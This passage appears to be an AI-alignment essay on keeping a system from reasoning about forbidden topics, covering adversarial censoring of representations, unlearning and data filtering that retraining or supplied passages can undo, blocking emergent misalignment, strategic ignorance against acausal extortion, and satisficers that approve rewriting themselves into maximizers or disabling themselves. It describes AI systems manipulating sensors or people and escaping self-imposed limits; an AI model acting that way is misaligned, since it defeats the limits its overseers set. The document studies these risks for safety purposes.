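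### Training a network to lose what it shouldn't know

AI researcher Patrick LaVictoire described a way to enforce such a level in *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, based on an idea from a MIRI workshop. He was concerned with AIs that solve a task by leaving its domain, for example by altering their own sensors or manipulating people. Forbidding every action outside a domain is hard when nobody can define the domain exactly, so he suggested keeping the AI from knowing too much about what lies outside it.

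The method applies to neural networks, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers, called internal representations, that later parts of the network use.

1. The main network learns its task in the usual way.
2. An adversary, a separate network, reads the main network's representations and tries to extract information about matters outside the domain. Training makes it as good at this as possible.
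3. Training normally adjusts a network along a gradient, the direction of change that most reduces its error. When the adversary's gradient reaches the main network, the method reverses its sign, so the main network changes in whatever way makes the adversary worse.
4. The erasure stops once the adversary does no better than a simple model of the outside world that the designers already know to be safe.

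One way to write what the main network minimizes is

task error + λ × max{0, B − A}

Here A is the adversary's error, B is the error of the safe baseline, and λ sets the strength of the censorship. If the baseline's error is 2.0 and the adversary's falls to 1.4, the network contains too much of the censored information, and the penalty is 0.6λ. The penalty drops to zero once the adversary's error returns to 2.0. Without that stopping point, training might erase so much information that the system couldn't do its task.

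LaVictoire suggested trying this on three tasks. A network could learn to play text-based adventure games while understanding human psychology no better than a basic language model does. It could improve a social network's news feed under the same restriction. Or it could do engineering or chemistry inside a sealed box, with only a simple model of the world outside. The adversary would also test what the AI knew about its own hardware, since that would be outside the box. The solvent system would fit this third task well.

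One objection in the discussion below the proposal is that the adversary needs a very specific definition of what is outside the domain. It can test for knowledge of human conversations if the designers give it human conversations to predict. But if they forget some other subject, the main network will find whatever solution works best without setting off that adversary. The person replying accepts this and sees no good way to censor all out-of-domain knowledge at once.

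Another reply concedes that the method won't hold against extremely capable systems, because it only makes the outside world look less promising to learn about. A system would normally start with obvious details just beyond the box, and it has less incentive to learn distant or subtle things before it knows those. Censoring the obvious details makes the rest less attractive to learn but doesn't rule it out. The formula has the same weakness. A penalty of 0.01 outweighs the benefit of knowing about the next room if that knowledge reduces the task error by 0.001, but it won't stop the network from learning a fact about its operators that would reduce the error by 0.5.

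One commenter proposed a whitelisting version. The designers first build a censor that could remove everything the system knows, for example by keeping the system from predicting its own inputs or by making its outputs indistinguishable from random bits. They then censor the censor so that it can't carry any information about the permitted domain, which leaves the system with only its knowledge of that domain. If the domain is chemistry, the designers have to supply examples only of chemistry, rather than of everything else. But those examples might imply a domain that is too small or too large, and it may be hard to tell which in advance.

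The commenter also suggested a test. A translation system that learns to translate between languages A and B, and between B and C, can often translate between A and C without having seen examples of that pair. Researchers could try to suppress only translation from A to C and see whether translation from C to A disappears too.

### Why a topic is hard to avoid

A comment on an AI alignment forum gives three reasons why it is hard to stop a mind from thinking about something. The first is entanglement, which defeats the exclusion of the basement. Two things may be linked by cause and effect, as a sensor reading and the power supply are, or one may be made of the other, as a computer is largely made of wires. They may also serve the same purpose, so that planning for one brings up the other, or work in similar ways, so that understanding one is partly understanding the other. For example, a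 solvent system that learns to negotiate with a supplier who might be bluffing has already learned something about extortion.

Thinking about a permitted topic also develops general skills. As the solvent system works, it gets better at planning, modeling hidden causes and checking arguments, so even if it never considers a distant mind, it will need less effort to do so later. The comment suggests this transfer may be an extreme form of entanglement, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

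The remaining obstacle is that the designers have to specify the forbidden topic in a way that works in every context and however the system divides up the subject. A component that recognizes thoughts about threatening superintelligences needs some representation of threatening superintelligences, so the safeguard may itself contain some of the content it is meant to exclude.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told language models not to mention a concept and then gave them distracting text. The instruction immediately made the concept more accessible, and the effect grew when the distracting text was longer or carried more meaning. Repetitive text helped the models suppress the concept. The researchers traced part of the effect to a few components in the middle of the network that amplified the forbidden words after earlier layers had suppressed them.

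*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how well one can recover a concept from a model's internal states. Recovery worked best when the prompt mentioned the concept, somewhat less well when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far less well when the concept was absent. Suppression therefore left much of the concept in place, though it didn't consistently make it more prominent than an ordinary mention would. A designer who wants the solvent system to ignore superintelligences would do better not to mention them in its instructions.

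The forum comment also proposes training an image-recognition network so that nobody could use its internal activity to tell two categories apart, then measuring how much further training it takes to restore the distinction. If the categories are entangled with everything else the network has learned, very little further training should be needed. Researchers have since run comparable tests on language models, mostly to keep them from helping people make weapons.

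### How cheaply removed knowledge returns

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but further training usually restores it quickly. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) applied three such methods to a model with 7 billion parameters and tested the results on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for knowledge useful to bioweapon makers. After 200 steps of further training on eight examples each, the models regained nearly all of their performance. One of the methods, K-FADE, was more resistant when the further training used general encyclopedia text, but training on related documents still reversed its effect.

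Such a quick recovery might mean that the model relearned the facts from the new training data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that can check this. The tester makes a model unlearn a set of facts, retrains it on some of them, and measures whether the others return. If they do, the model must have kept them, because the retraining could not have taught them. The paper cites 2024 work by Deeb and Roger in which recovery rates exceeded 88%, which suggests that unlearning mostly makes knowledge harder to reach without deleting it.

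How easily a model recovers removed material depends partly on the unlearning method. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and then trained on a random tenth of what they had unlearned. The experiments measured the shortest prompt that made a model reproduce the rest of a removed answer. Models that used a new kind of update, which takes account of the structure of the network's weight matrices, revealed less than models with standard updates for every unlearning objective in the study. The best combination of update and objective stayed close to a model that had never seen the material. This is encouraging, but there are more ways for a model to relearn an entire field than a tenth of a dataset.

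Keeping the material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models had much less of the targeted knowledge and no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the forbidden material, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. Retraining on encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

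O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, reasoning that wrong beliefs would be harder to replace than missing ones. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often increased the models' measured knowledge. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the subject's concepts to guess well on the tests.

Data can be filtered more precisely than this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Small fragments can matter. Earlier research found that the language model GPT-2 had picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered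 model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

These results count against the strongest version of the entanglement argument, since biology and medicine overlap heavily and the models still kept most of one without the other. They don't show how long the ignorance lasts. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested their DETER method, which adds one step after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table gives the amount of retraining in millions of tokens. RMU is a common unlearning method that scrambles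 a model's internal representations of the forbidden subject. The researchers applied it to models already trained with document filtering.

| Model parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

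At the largest size, models needed about 20 times as much retraining after suppression during pretraining as after document filtering. Yet the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 20 billion tokens for the largest, and 2.09 million tokens of retraining is about 0.01% of that. Transfer probably explains much of this, since a model already trained on English and biology has most of what it needs to learn medicine.

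Suppression also affected neighboring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi scored each model by how little probability it assigned to the correct answers to exam questions, so higher scores are worse. In the largest model, the score rose by 4.09 for medicine and 0.59 for biology compared with an unfiltered model. In the smallest model, the increases were 3.94 and 1.01, so the damage to biology fell as the models grew. Larger models may separate related subjects more cleanly, which would make exclusion easier as systems become more capable.

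The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering here are hard to compare with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model predicted the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which it may do partly by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts. On medical exam questions, the model that had undergone suppression still trailed the filtered one at the end of retraining. The solvent system is better judged by tests of specific facts if the danger lies in detailed knowledge, or by general familiarity if the danger lies in taking up the topic at all.

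All of these tests assume that someone deliberately retrains the model. A company that controls its own system can prevent that, or repeat the unlearning after each update, as *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* recommends. But a model can also use forbidden knowledge without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions together with passages that contained the answers, and the models did well, because filtering removes what a model remembers but not its ability to reason about what it reads. An additional safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of the subject stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

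### Blocking a concept while the system learns

Concept ablation targets the concepts a model uses, so it is closer to epistemic exclusion. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied it to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They found directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts, such as violence or secrecy, and removed them throughout training. The trained models still wrote insecure code, but they gave harmful answers less often, by a factor of 18 in one model and 6 in another.

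The method depends on isolating the concept. It failed on a task that required the model to distinguish a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate directions for such closely related ideas. They also warn that a model may work around the removal if the directions don't capture the whole concept.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 internal features, out of tens of thousands, that controlled emergent misalignment in a model with 8 billion parameters. They then penalized any training step that strengthened these features in the harmful direction. Averaged over six subjects, this reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers became more common by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. When they trained the model for longer, the misalignment gradually returned, even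 under strong penalties.

The researchers then looked for how the misalignment had returned. It still came back when they froze every layer after the penalized one, so the later layers weren't essential to its return. It disappeared when they replaced the penalized layer's activity with the original model's. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer or originating before it, apparently through features they hadn't blocked. The researchers searched again and found some of these features, and blocking them as well kept misalignment lower.

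This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted for the basement. Under continued pressure to do well on the task, training produced a substitute that served the same function as the blocked features. The model didn't intend this, so designers can't rely on a system's good behavior to prevent it. But emergent misalignment is a tendency in behavior, and the experiment doesn't show how easily a model would rebuild a blocked topic. A topic that contributes little to the task should create less pressure, which makes distant superintelligences a better topic to exclude than the weather, at least until the system is so reliable that its only remaining risks are exotic.

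### Whether an AI should avoid thinking about aliens

Keeping an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences is harder than keeping it ignorant of medical facts. A system that never reads about a drug's side effects stays ignorant of them, because nobody can deduce them from general principles. The simulation idea takes only a few premises, so a capable system could reach it from ordinary physics and computer science. Yudkowsky acknowledges on Arbital that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally consider alien civilizations when explaining the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of them. He still recommends the exclusion, because no known task requires an AI to think about distant superintelligences unless the AI is meant to act as an autonomous power in the world.

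Commenters below the page dispute whether the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence is worth any effort. The critic, named as Paul Christiano in a copy of the page titled *distant SIs*, finds the concern unconvincing, partly because it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a much better way to develop a powerful AI than whatever people were already doing. That would require AI development on Earth to be very slow, a course he considers a dead end for other reasons.

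His main argument is about calibration, meaning how well an AI's confidence matches its actual reliability. He expects that a system with enough computing power to simulate a superintelligence will already be thinking about how to think, and will have to judge which thoughts it can safely have. To do that, it must judge its own robustness correctly, a problem he thinks designers essentially have to solve anyway. A well-calibrated solvent system that doubted its ability to contain a hostile mind would decline to model one without anyone having to forbid the topic.

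Yudkowsky replied that the danger is an AI with limited preferences containing a hostile mind without such limits. Suppose the solvent system settles for using 1% of its hardware. The hostile mind it is modeling would use the other 99%, and the system may make little effort to stop it, because its designers built it to make little effort at anything. He thought designers who direct a system's resources this way and ignore the problem should expect the system to fail.

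The reply doesn't fully answer Christiano, because a system could have modest goals and still be well calibrated about what it can contain. It does weaken his claim that designers have to solve the problem anyway. A mild system may have little reason to examine its own robustness, and its designers can't safely test its judgment by letting it model a hostile superintelligence. An exclusion that works most of the time would be useful while that judgment remains untested, and according to Yudkowsky, it wouldn't take away anything the system needs for its tasks.

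Christiano also argued that worries AI researchers will dismiss as crazy need stronger support than this one has, because a few bad examples could discredit people who raise sounder worries. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't bring it up early with people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously. He compared it to nanotechnology, which he also leaves out of such conversations even though he finds the physics straightforward.

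## When leaving a question unexamined is rational

A system that refuses to think about distant superintelligences gives up information it could have had. When that information is free, a theorem of standard decision theory, published by I. J. Good in 1967, seems to rule this out. Savage had already proved a version, and Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched another on two manuscript pages in the 1920s. But the theorem has exceptions, and some of them support a cap on inquiry much better than others.

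### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can choose an action now or first make a free observation with possible results e_1, e_2 and so on. Write P(e_k) for the probability of a result and EU(a | e_k) for the expected utility of action a given that result. An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for every possible result:

value of choosing now = max_a Σ_k P(e_k) EU(a | e_k)

An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result:

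value of looking first = Σ_k P(e_k) max_a EU(a | e_k)

Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the top line is the maximum of an average and the bottom line is an average of maxima. The bottom line can't be smaller, because the best action for each result does at least as well, given that result, as any action chosen in advance. The two are equal only if one action is best whatever the result.

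In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes a race between two horses, A and B, that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so the best choice is not to bet. But A has a three-in-four chance of winning if it rains, and B has the same chance if it's sunny. Someone who hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the likelier winner and expect to gain 25 cents.

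Skyrms spells out several assumptions that the proof needs. The observation must not change the situation it is about, as it does in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Finally, it needs precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs. Some people take this as a reason to reject theories that allow such beliefs.

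The solvent system can't observe distant superintelligences, but the theorem also covers thinking without new observations. Skyrms shows that it holds whenever the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning. Roughly, this means that if the agent learned it would end up 10% confident in something, it would become 10% confident now. Its current probability must then equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Suppose the system gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of one in a billion but expects a week of speculation to raise this to one in a thousand, whatever arguments it finds. It should either raise the probability now or distrust the speculation, in which case the theorem gives it no reason to start.

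### Information that costs something

Thinking always uses time and computation, so it is never free in Good's sense. In an example from Icard's *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014), a traveler doesn't know which of two trains to take. The timetable is upstairs, and both trains will leave before the traveler gets back. Suppose arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late 6 and missing the appointment 0. Checking is worth 6, since the traveler will then arrive late. Guessing is worth 5 if both trains are equally likely to be right, but 7 if the traveler is 70% sure of one of them.

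Deciding whether to check also takes effort. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in 1967 that this effort is usually small enough to ignore. A programmer might spend ten minutes choosing an approximate method that saves hours of computing. Icard objects that nothing guarantees the decision will take so much less time than it saves. Working out how long to think about the simulation hypothesis could take nearly as long as thinking about it.

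Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a common view that every apparent exception to Good's theorem is really a hidden cost of this kind. If that were true, it would be hard to justify a cap that holds regardless of the stakes, because such a cap needs a reason that doesn't weaken as the stakes grow. A cost of one unit per computation is a good reason not to investigate a trivial question, but it hardly matters when 10^18 units are at stake.

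### When others can predict who looks

Leaving a question unexamined can be rational when other agents may respond to what someone knows. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how apparent weaknesses, including ignorance, can help in a conflict. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes his example of a business that hires an agency to collect its debts. The agency can contact the debtors, but the debtors' pleas and threats no longer reach the business. The U.S. Army War College's *How Much for the Pen* explains that this works because nobody can coerce a person who doesn't know what they are supposed to do.

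Acausal extortion is a stronger case, because the demand reaches the victim only through the victim's own reasoning. Suppose the solvent system's work is worth 10, and giving in to a threat leaves it with 2. The threatener loses 1 by making the threat and gains 5 if the system gives in. If the system refuses, the threatener punishes it, and the threatener loses another 2 while the system loses 100. The table lists the system's payoff first and the threatener's second.

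| The system's policy | Threat made | No threat made |
|---|---|---|
| Never models threateners | −90, −3 | 10, 0 |
| Models them and gives in | 2, 4 | 10, 0 |
| Models them and refuses | −90, −3 | 10, 0 |

A threatener that can predict the system's policy gains only by threatening a system that gives in. If the threatener knows that the system never models threateners, it makes no threat and the system keeps its 10.

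The protection depends on that prediction. Suppose the threatener can't tell individual systems apart but knows that a fraction f of them give in. Threatening all of them earns it 4f − 3(1 − f) on average, which is positive if f is above 3/7, or about 43%. A system that never looks then gets −90 because enough other systems give in. If the threat is a bluff, though, a system that never looks keeps its 10 whether or not the threatener can predict it, while a system that gives in loses 8.

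Prediction might be easier than it sounds. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who argues that distant civilizations wouldn't need to simulate each other in detail to reach agreements. They could do it with less computation, through short arguments or proofs about what the other would do. A threatener could perhaps use the same method to establish that a system never models it. But if short arguments are enough, the system might also be exposed to threats after very little thought, and a ban on detailed simulations wouldn't protect it.

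The table also shows that refusing, as Fiona does, works exactly as well as not looking. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) suggests other ways for a victim to protect itself without staying ignorant. One is a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail, which here would have to exceed 92 to make giving in worse than the threatened punishment. Another applies to threats that work only when paired with a promise. For example, spies won't come forward under threat of being hunted down unless the authorities also promise them immunity. A victim who can renounce such a promise in advance deters the threat, because giving in would no longer help the victim.

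Not looking still has some advantages over refusing. It saves computation, avoids break-out and mindcrime, and works for a system that can't be sure it would refuse once it understood the threat. But a designer who trusts the system to refuse can't justify a cap with the extortion argument alone.

Decision theorists also disagree about whether a prediction can make looking irrational. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected the person to take that box alone. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the closed box. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges actions by what they indicate. It refuses to look because it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so looking indicates that the closed box is empty. An agent that follows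 causal decision theory judges actions by what they bring about. It doesn't have this reason to refuse, because looking can't remove money that is already there.

A causal decision theorist would therefore see little point in ignoring a superintelligence that the system can't affect, because no policy of the system's could remove the superintelligence's incentive. Giving in would be equally pointless. This changes if the system might be one of the superintelligence's simulations, because the system's choice could then affect what happens to it.

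An agent that never looks also can't tell a threat from a useful warning. A comment on *Thomas Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* discusses someone who disables a radio's receiver so that a partner has to come to them. The commenter imagines broadcasting from a hill that looks like a pointy hat while the partner waits on a similar hill 20 miles away, unable to tell them about the mistake. The solvent system might similarly treat a supplier's message about an explosive impurity as an attempt to pressure it.

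Strategic ignorance protects a system only from dangers that depend on what it knows or how it responds. An asteroid or a toxic by-product does the same damage whether or not the system has thought about it. A cap on inquiry based on this argument should therefore cover only hypotheses about beings that respond to the system's reasoning, and the system has to examine a hypothesis briefly to find out whether the cap applies.

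### Expecting to reason badly

Neth argues that free, relevant information can be worth refusing if an agent isn't certain that it will reason correctly afterwards. Suppose Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The result of the first toss raises the probability of the same result on the second to two thirds. She can decline to bet, make a moderate bet that wins or loses $1, or make a risky bet that wins $2 or loses $10.

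If Ann sees the first toss and reasons correctly, she makes the moderate bet on the same result and gains a third of a dollar on average. But she might overreact and become 90% confident instead. The risky bet would then look worth 80 cents, although by her present judgment it loses $2 on average. If ε is the probability that she overreacts, seeing the toss is worth

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

This is negative when ε is greater than 1/7, so Ann should then decide without looking. This holds even if she reasons well, as long as she has evidence that she might not, for instance because people like her often overreact.

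Unlike the effort of thinking, expected error doesn't become a weaker reason to leave a question unexamined as the stakes rise. If every payoff is 10^15 times as large, the threshold is still 1/7, because the benefit of good reasoning and the harm of bad reasoning grow by the same factor. Expected error is therefore a better basis for a cap that ignores the stakes, provided that the probability of error is high for the topic. It plausibly is for distant superintelligences, since the system gets no feedback that could expose a mistake.

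Neth also thinks it can be rational to avoid a manipulative person who says only true things, since the listener may give those things too much weight. A system may likewise give too much weight to the arguments for obeying a distant superintelligence, even if nobody designed them to manipulate. A system that searches for arguments about enormous stakes will tend to find the ones that would move it most.

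In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a case where looking harms a person who updates correctly on what they see. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, and a person who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, so an even number seems twice as likely as an odd one. The person then pays 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and loses. If the hand is at an even position, an odd number seems more likely, and the same bet on odd loses too. The person should therefore either decline both bets or not look. The example relies on the disputed assumption that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is.

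Self-distrust could also become an excuse for avoiding any unwelcome question. The system has to estimate ε, and it could get that wrong too. A less drastic option is to think about the topic but act on the conclusion only with its operators' approval. Ann could safely watch the first toss if someone else had to approve her risky bets. This doesn't help if the thinking itself is dangerous, as it is with break-out.

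### Ignoring what may matter most

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) defends ignoring large but obscure consequences in everyday decisions. Thorstad and Mogensen start from the idea that most of an action's expected value may lie in its effects on the distant future. For example, someone who gets up early might get more writing done, with a minute chance of producing a work of philosophy that people study for as long as they have studied Plato's *Republic*. Nobody can estimate such effects, and trying to model them before getting up would take years.

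Thorstad and Mogensen reject several easy answers. They argue that gathering more evidence makes the problem worse, and that possible good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, because people usually have some evidence on each side. They also reject ignoring outcomes below some probability threshold, since nobody can tell whether such tiny probabilities are above or below it.

Their solution is to separate what it is rational to do from how it is rational to decide. An investor who buys the best available stock because voices in his head told him to has made the right choice in an irrational way. A good procedure can also use very little of the available information. They think someone with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of the long-term effects, while someone with $500 should use a rough model or let a larger organization decide. Someone wondering whether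 to get up should, in their view, consider only the short term.

Part of the justification is that extra effort eventually costs more than it gains. The other part is that considering more information can make predictions worse. In statistics, a model's expected error has three components:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance is how much a model's predictions change when it is fitted to different data. Adding the driver's weight to a model that predicts how long cars last is likely to increase the variance more than it reduces the bias. Predictions about the distant future need many such inputs and can't be tested against past observations. The same applies to an elaborate model of what a superintelligence wants, so the solvent system could plausibly do better by carrying on with the chemistry.

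This doesn't justify a cap that ignores the stakes, because Thorstad and Mogensen want more careful modeling when more is at stake. They must mean "stakes" more narrowly than all the value an action might affect, or getting up early would count as a high-stakes decision. The relevant stakes are presumably how much the outcome would improve with better deliberation. For a hypothesis with 10^18 at stake, even a slight improvement could justify a great deal of effort, so the argument from effort fails. The argument from variance still holds if more thinking wouldn't improve the prediction at all.

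Simple rules may have worked well on problems where people could see the results, but *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* questions whether this shows that they work over thousands of years. The objection also applies to using ordinary research habits to decide how to treat a distant superintelligence. But it doesn't favor elaborate models, which have no better record on such questions.

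Thorstad has since developed the separation of levels into a broader account of inquiry, including in his book *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024). He has also extended the study of heuristics from individuals to institutions that plan under deep uncertainty. On his account of inquiry, a rational way of deliberating may sometimes lead to an irrational choice, because judging the deliberation is different from judging the choice. A system with resources to spare could therefore be right to follow a cap that occasionally makes it miss the best action, as long as the cap is a good procedure overall.

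### Keeping to an earlier decision

Even a good procedure is of little use if the agent reconsiders it every time someone mentions a larger number. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that plans are useful partly because people don't keep reopening them. A person who has decided to take the train can buy a ticket, arrange to be met and stop comparing routes. In Bratman's view, not reconsidering can be rational if the habit behind it generally serves the person well, even if reconsidering would have produced a better plan this time.

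Richard Holton applied a similar idea to temptation in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). In his account, a resolution is an intention formed to withstand desires a person expects to have later. Someone who has resolved not to drink at a party may find, once there, that one drink seems reasonable. Temptation has changed the person's judgment, so reopening the question would probably mean giving in. The person can notice the temptation without reopening the question. This approach suits a system that expects to reason badly about superintelligences, since it could decide on a cap while thinking clearly and then refuse to reconsider it in response to the arguments it was meant to guard against.

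The main criticism is that a habit of not reconsidering can be good in general but wrong in a particular case. If an agent can see that reconsidering would help this time, keeping to the habit looks like rule worship. An agent also can't easily tell whether its judgment has become distorted or it has learned something important. Holton allows for reconsideration when relevant circumstances change, but the system then has to decide whether a new argument about superintelligences counts as such a change.

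In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), an agent adopts the best overall plan and follows it, even at points where it would choose differently if it were starting afresh. It doesn't have to avoid thinking to do this. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to steer toward the Sirens, but a resolute Odysseus would have listened to them untied and sailed on. Likewise, a resolute solvent system could examine a threat as closely as it liked and still refuse. The theory therefore suits limits on action better than limits on thought, though an agent could also be resolute about a plan to stop thinking.

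Critics object that when the time comes to act on a plan, only future consequences should matter. If a threatener wasn't deterred and will now carry out its punishment, the agent no longer gains anything by refusing. McClennen answers that agents who can keep to their plans do better overall than agents who can't. That gives designers reason to want such an agent, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who are asking what the agent should do once the plan no longer benefits it. Kosonen's disaster case shows how bad it can be to follow a plan at that point.

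### The price of a cap

All of this assumes that little is lost when the system stops thinking, but some improbable, high-stakes hypotheses deserve a lot of work. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the new solvent reacts with a chemical used in water treatment and poisons a city, a loss of 10^12 on the system's scale. The system could find out with 50,000 computations, each counting as a loss of 1, and could then prevent the disaster with no further loss. Investigating has an expected benefit of a million. A budget of 1,000 computations saves 49,000 but gives up that million, because it sets the same limit for investigating the poisoning as for an idle thought about simulations.

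In the summer of 1942, at a meeting on nuclear weapon design led by Robert Oppenheimer in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. In a detailed 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller assumed reaction rates at the high end of what seemed possible and found that the burning air would still lose energy through radiation faster than the reactions could supply it.

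A short inquiry by a few people was enough to make the catastrophe look very unlikely. Comparing the energy gained with the energy lost gave them a limit that covered many possibilities at once, so they didn't need to predict exactly what the explosion would do. A fixed amount of work can be very productive on a question like this. But the physicists stopped because of what they had found, not because they had used up a budget. If Bethe's first calculation had come out the other way, it would have been reckless to test the bomb merely because the time for review had run out, and the safe default would have been to postpone the test.

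Their answer was also not entirely final. The 1946 report recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Nuclear calculations can leave out an important reaction. The Castle Bravo test in 1954 released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times the expected amount, because the designers had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute. Schelling also recalls press speculation after the war that the atmosphere might withstand only a certain number of nuclear explosions. Someone proposed setting off all but one of that number, so that nobody would dare to use another bomb.

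Designers could therefore have the system give every hypothesis a small first review and continue only where it finds something to measure or calculate. If the solvent system gave 1,000 hypotheses 1,000 computations each, it would use a million. Extending ten of these reviews to 50,000 computations each would add 490,000. The water-treatment hypothesis would qualify for a longer review, because the system can calculate how two chemicals react. The simulation hypothesis probably wouldn't, because it has no equivalent of the energy balance that Bethe calculated, and raising the stakes from 10^15 to 10^18 wouldn't change that. The system would still miss any real hazard that looked equally intractable after 1,000 computations.

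## Whether a capable agent would keep its limits

A capable system that can rewrite itself could drop a limit on its thinking without a hostile motive. The limit might get in the way of its task, or its rules might permit the change.

### How a satisficer becomes a maximizer

Suppose a satisficer approves any policy π with an expected utility of at least θ. One policy open to it, M, is to rewrite itself as a maximizer, which will then take the best option available. If rewriting costs nothing, M does at least as well as any other policy. So if any policy π reaches the threshold,

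E[U | M] ≥ E[U | π] ≥ θ

and the satisficer approves M as well. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gave a version of this argument. Arbital's *Other-izing* concludes that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of staying as it is but also approves of becoming a maximizer.

If the solvent system's threshold is 0.95, it might expect 0.97 from staying a satisficer and 0.999 from becoming a maximizer. Both options meet the threshold, and becoming a maximizer would still meet it if the rewrite lowered the 0.999 by 0.049.

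Armstrong thought a satisficer would often have a positive reason to become a maximizer, beyond merely approving the change. If meeting its standard takes a complicated strategy, it may be easier to switch and let the maximizer carry the strategy out. A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which switching is the only way to meet the target. Sally, a satisficer whose target is 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which misses her target. As a maximizer she would turn down the 9 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she becomes a maximizer before the toss.

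Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it, but then she would already be acting like a maximizer in this game. Another commenter objected that her utility should stop rising at 9 paperclips, so that she would value 9 and 10 equally and have no reason to switch. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. As the pink car example showed, an agent like that can still go to extremes to make success slightly more certain.

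The inequality can fail if other agents treat maximizers worse, an exception Armstrong allows for. It can also fail for real machines, since a program that tries to maximize with limited computing power may do worse than one that accepts a good-enough result. But a satisficer could still approve a maximizer as its successor, because the successor only has to be good enough. A system asked for a solvent might never reason about distant superintelligences, yet approve a successor that spends most of its reasoning on them, provided the successor still produces the solvent.

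Armstrong tried to design an agent that would insist on continuing to satisfice, but couldn't get it to work. If the rule is that expected utility must never fall below the threshold, the agent can blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reaches the threshold, so that no new information can lower its estimate.

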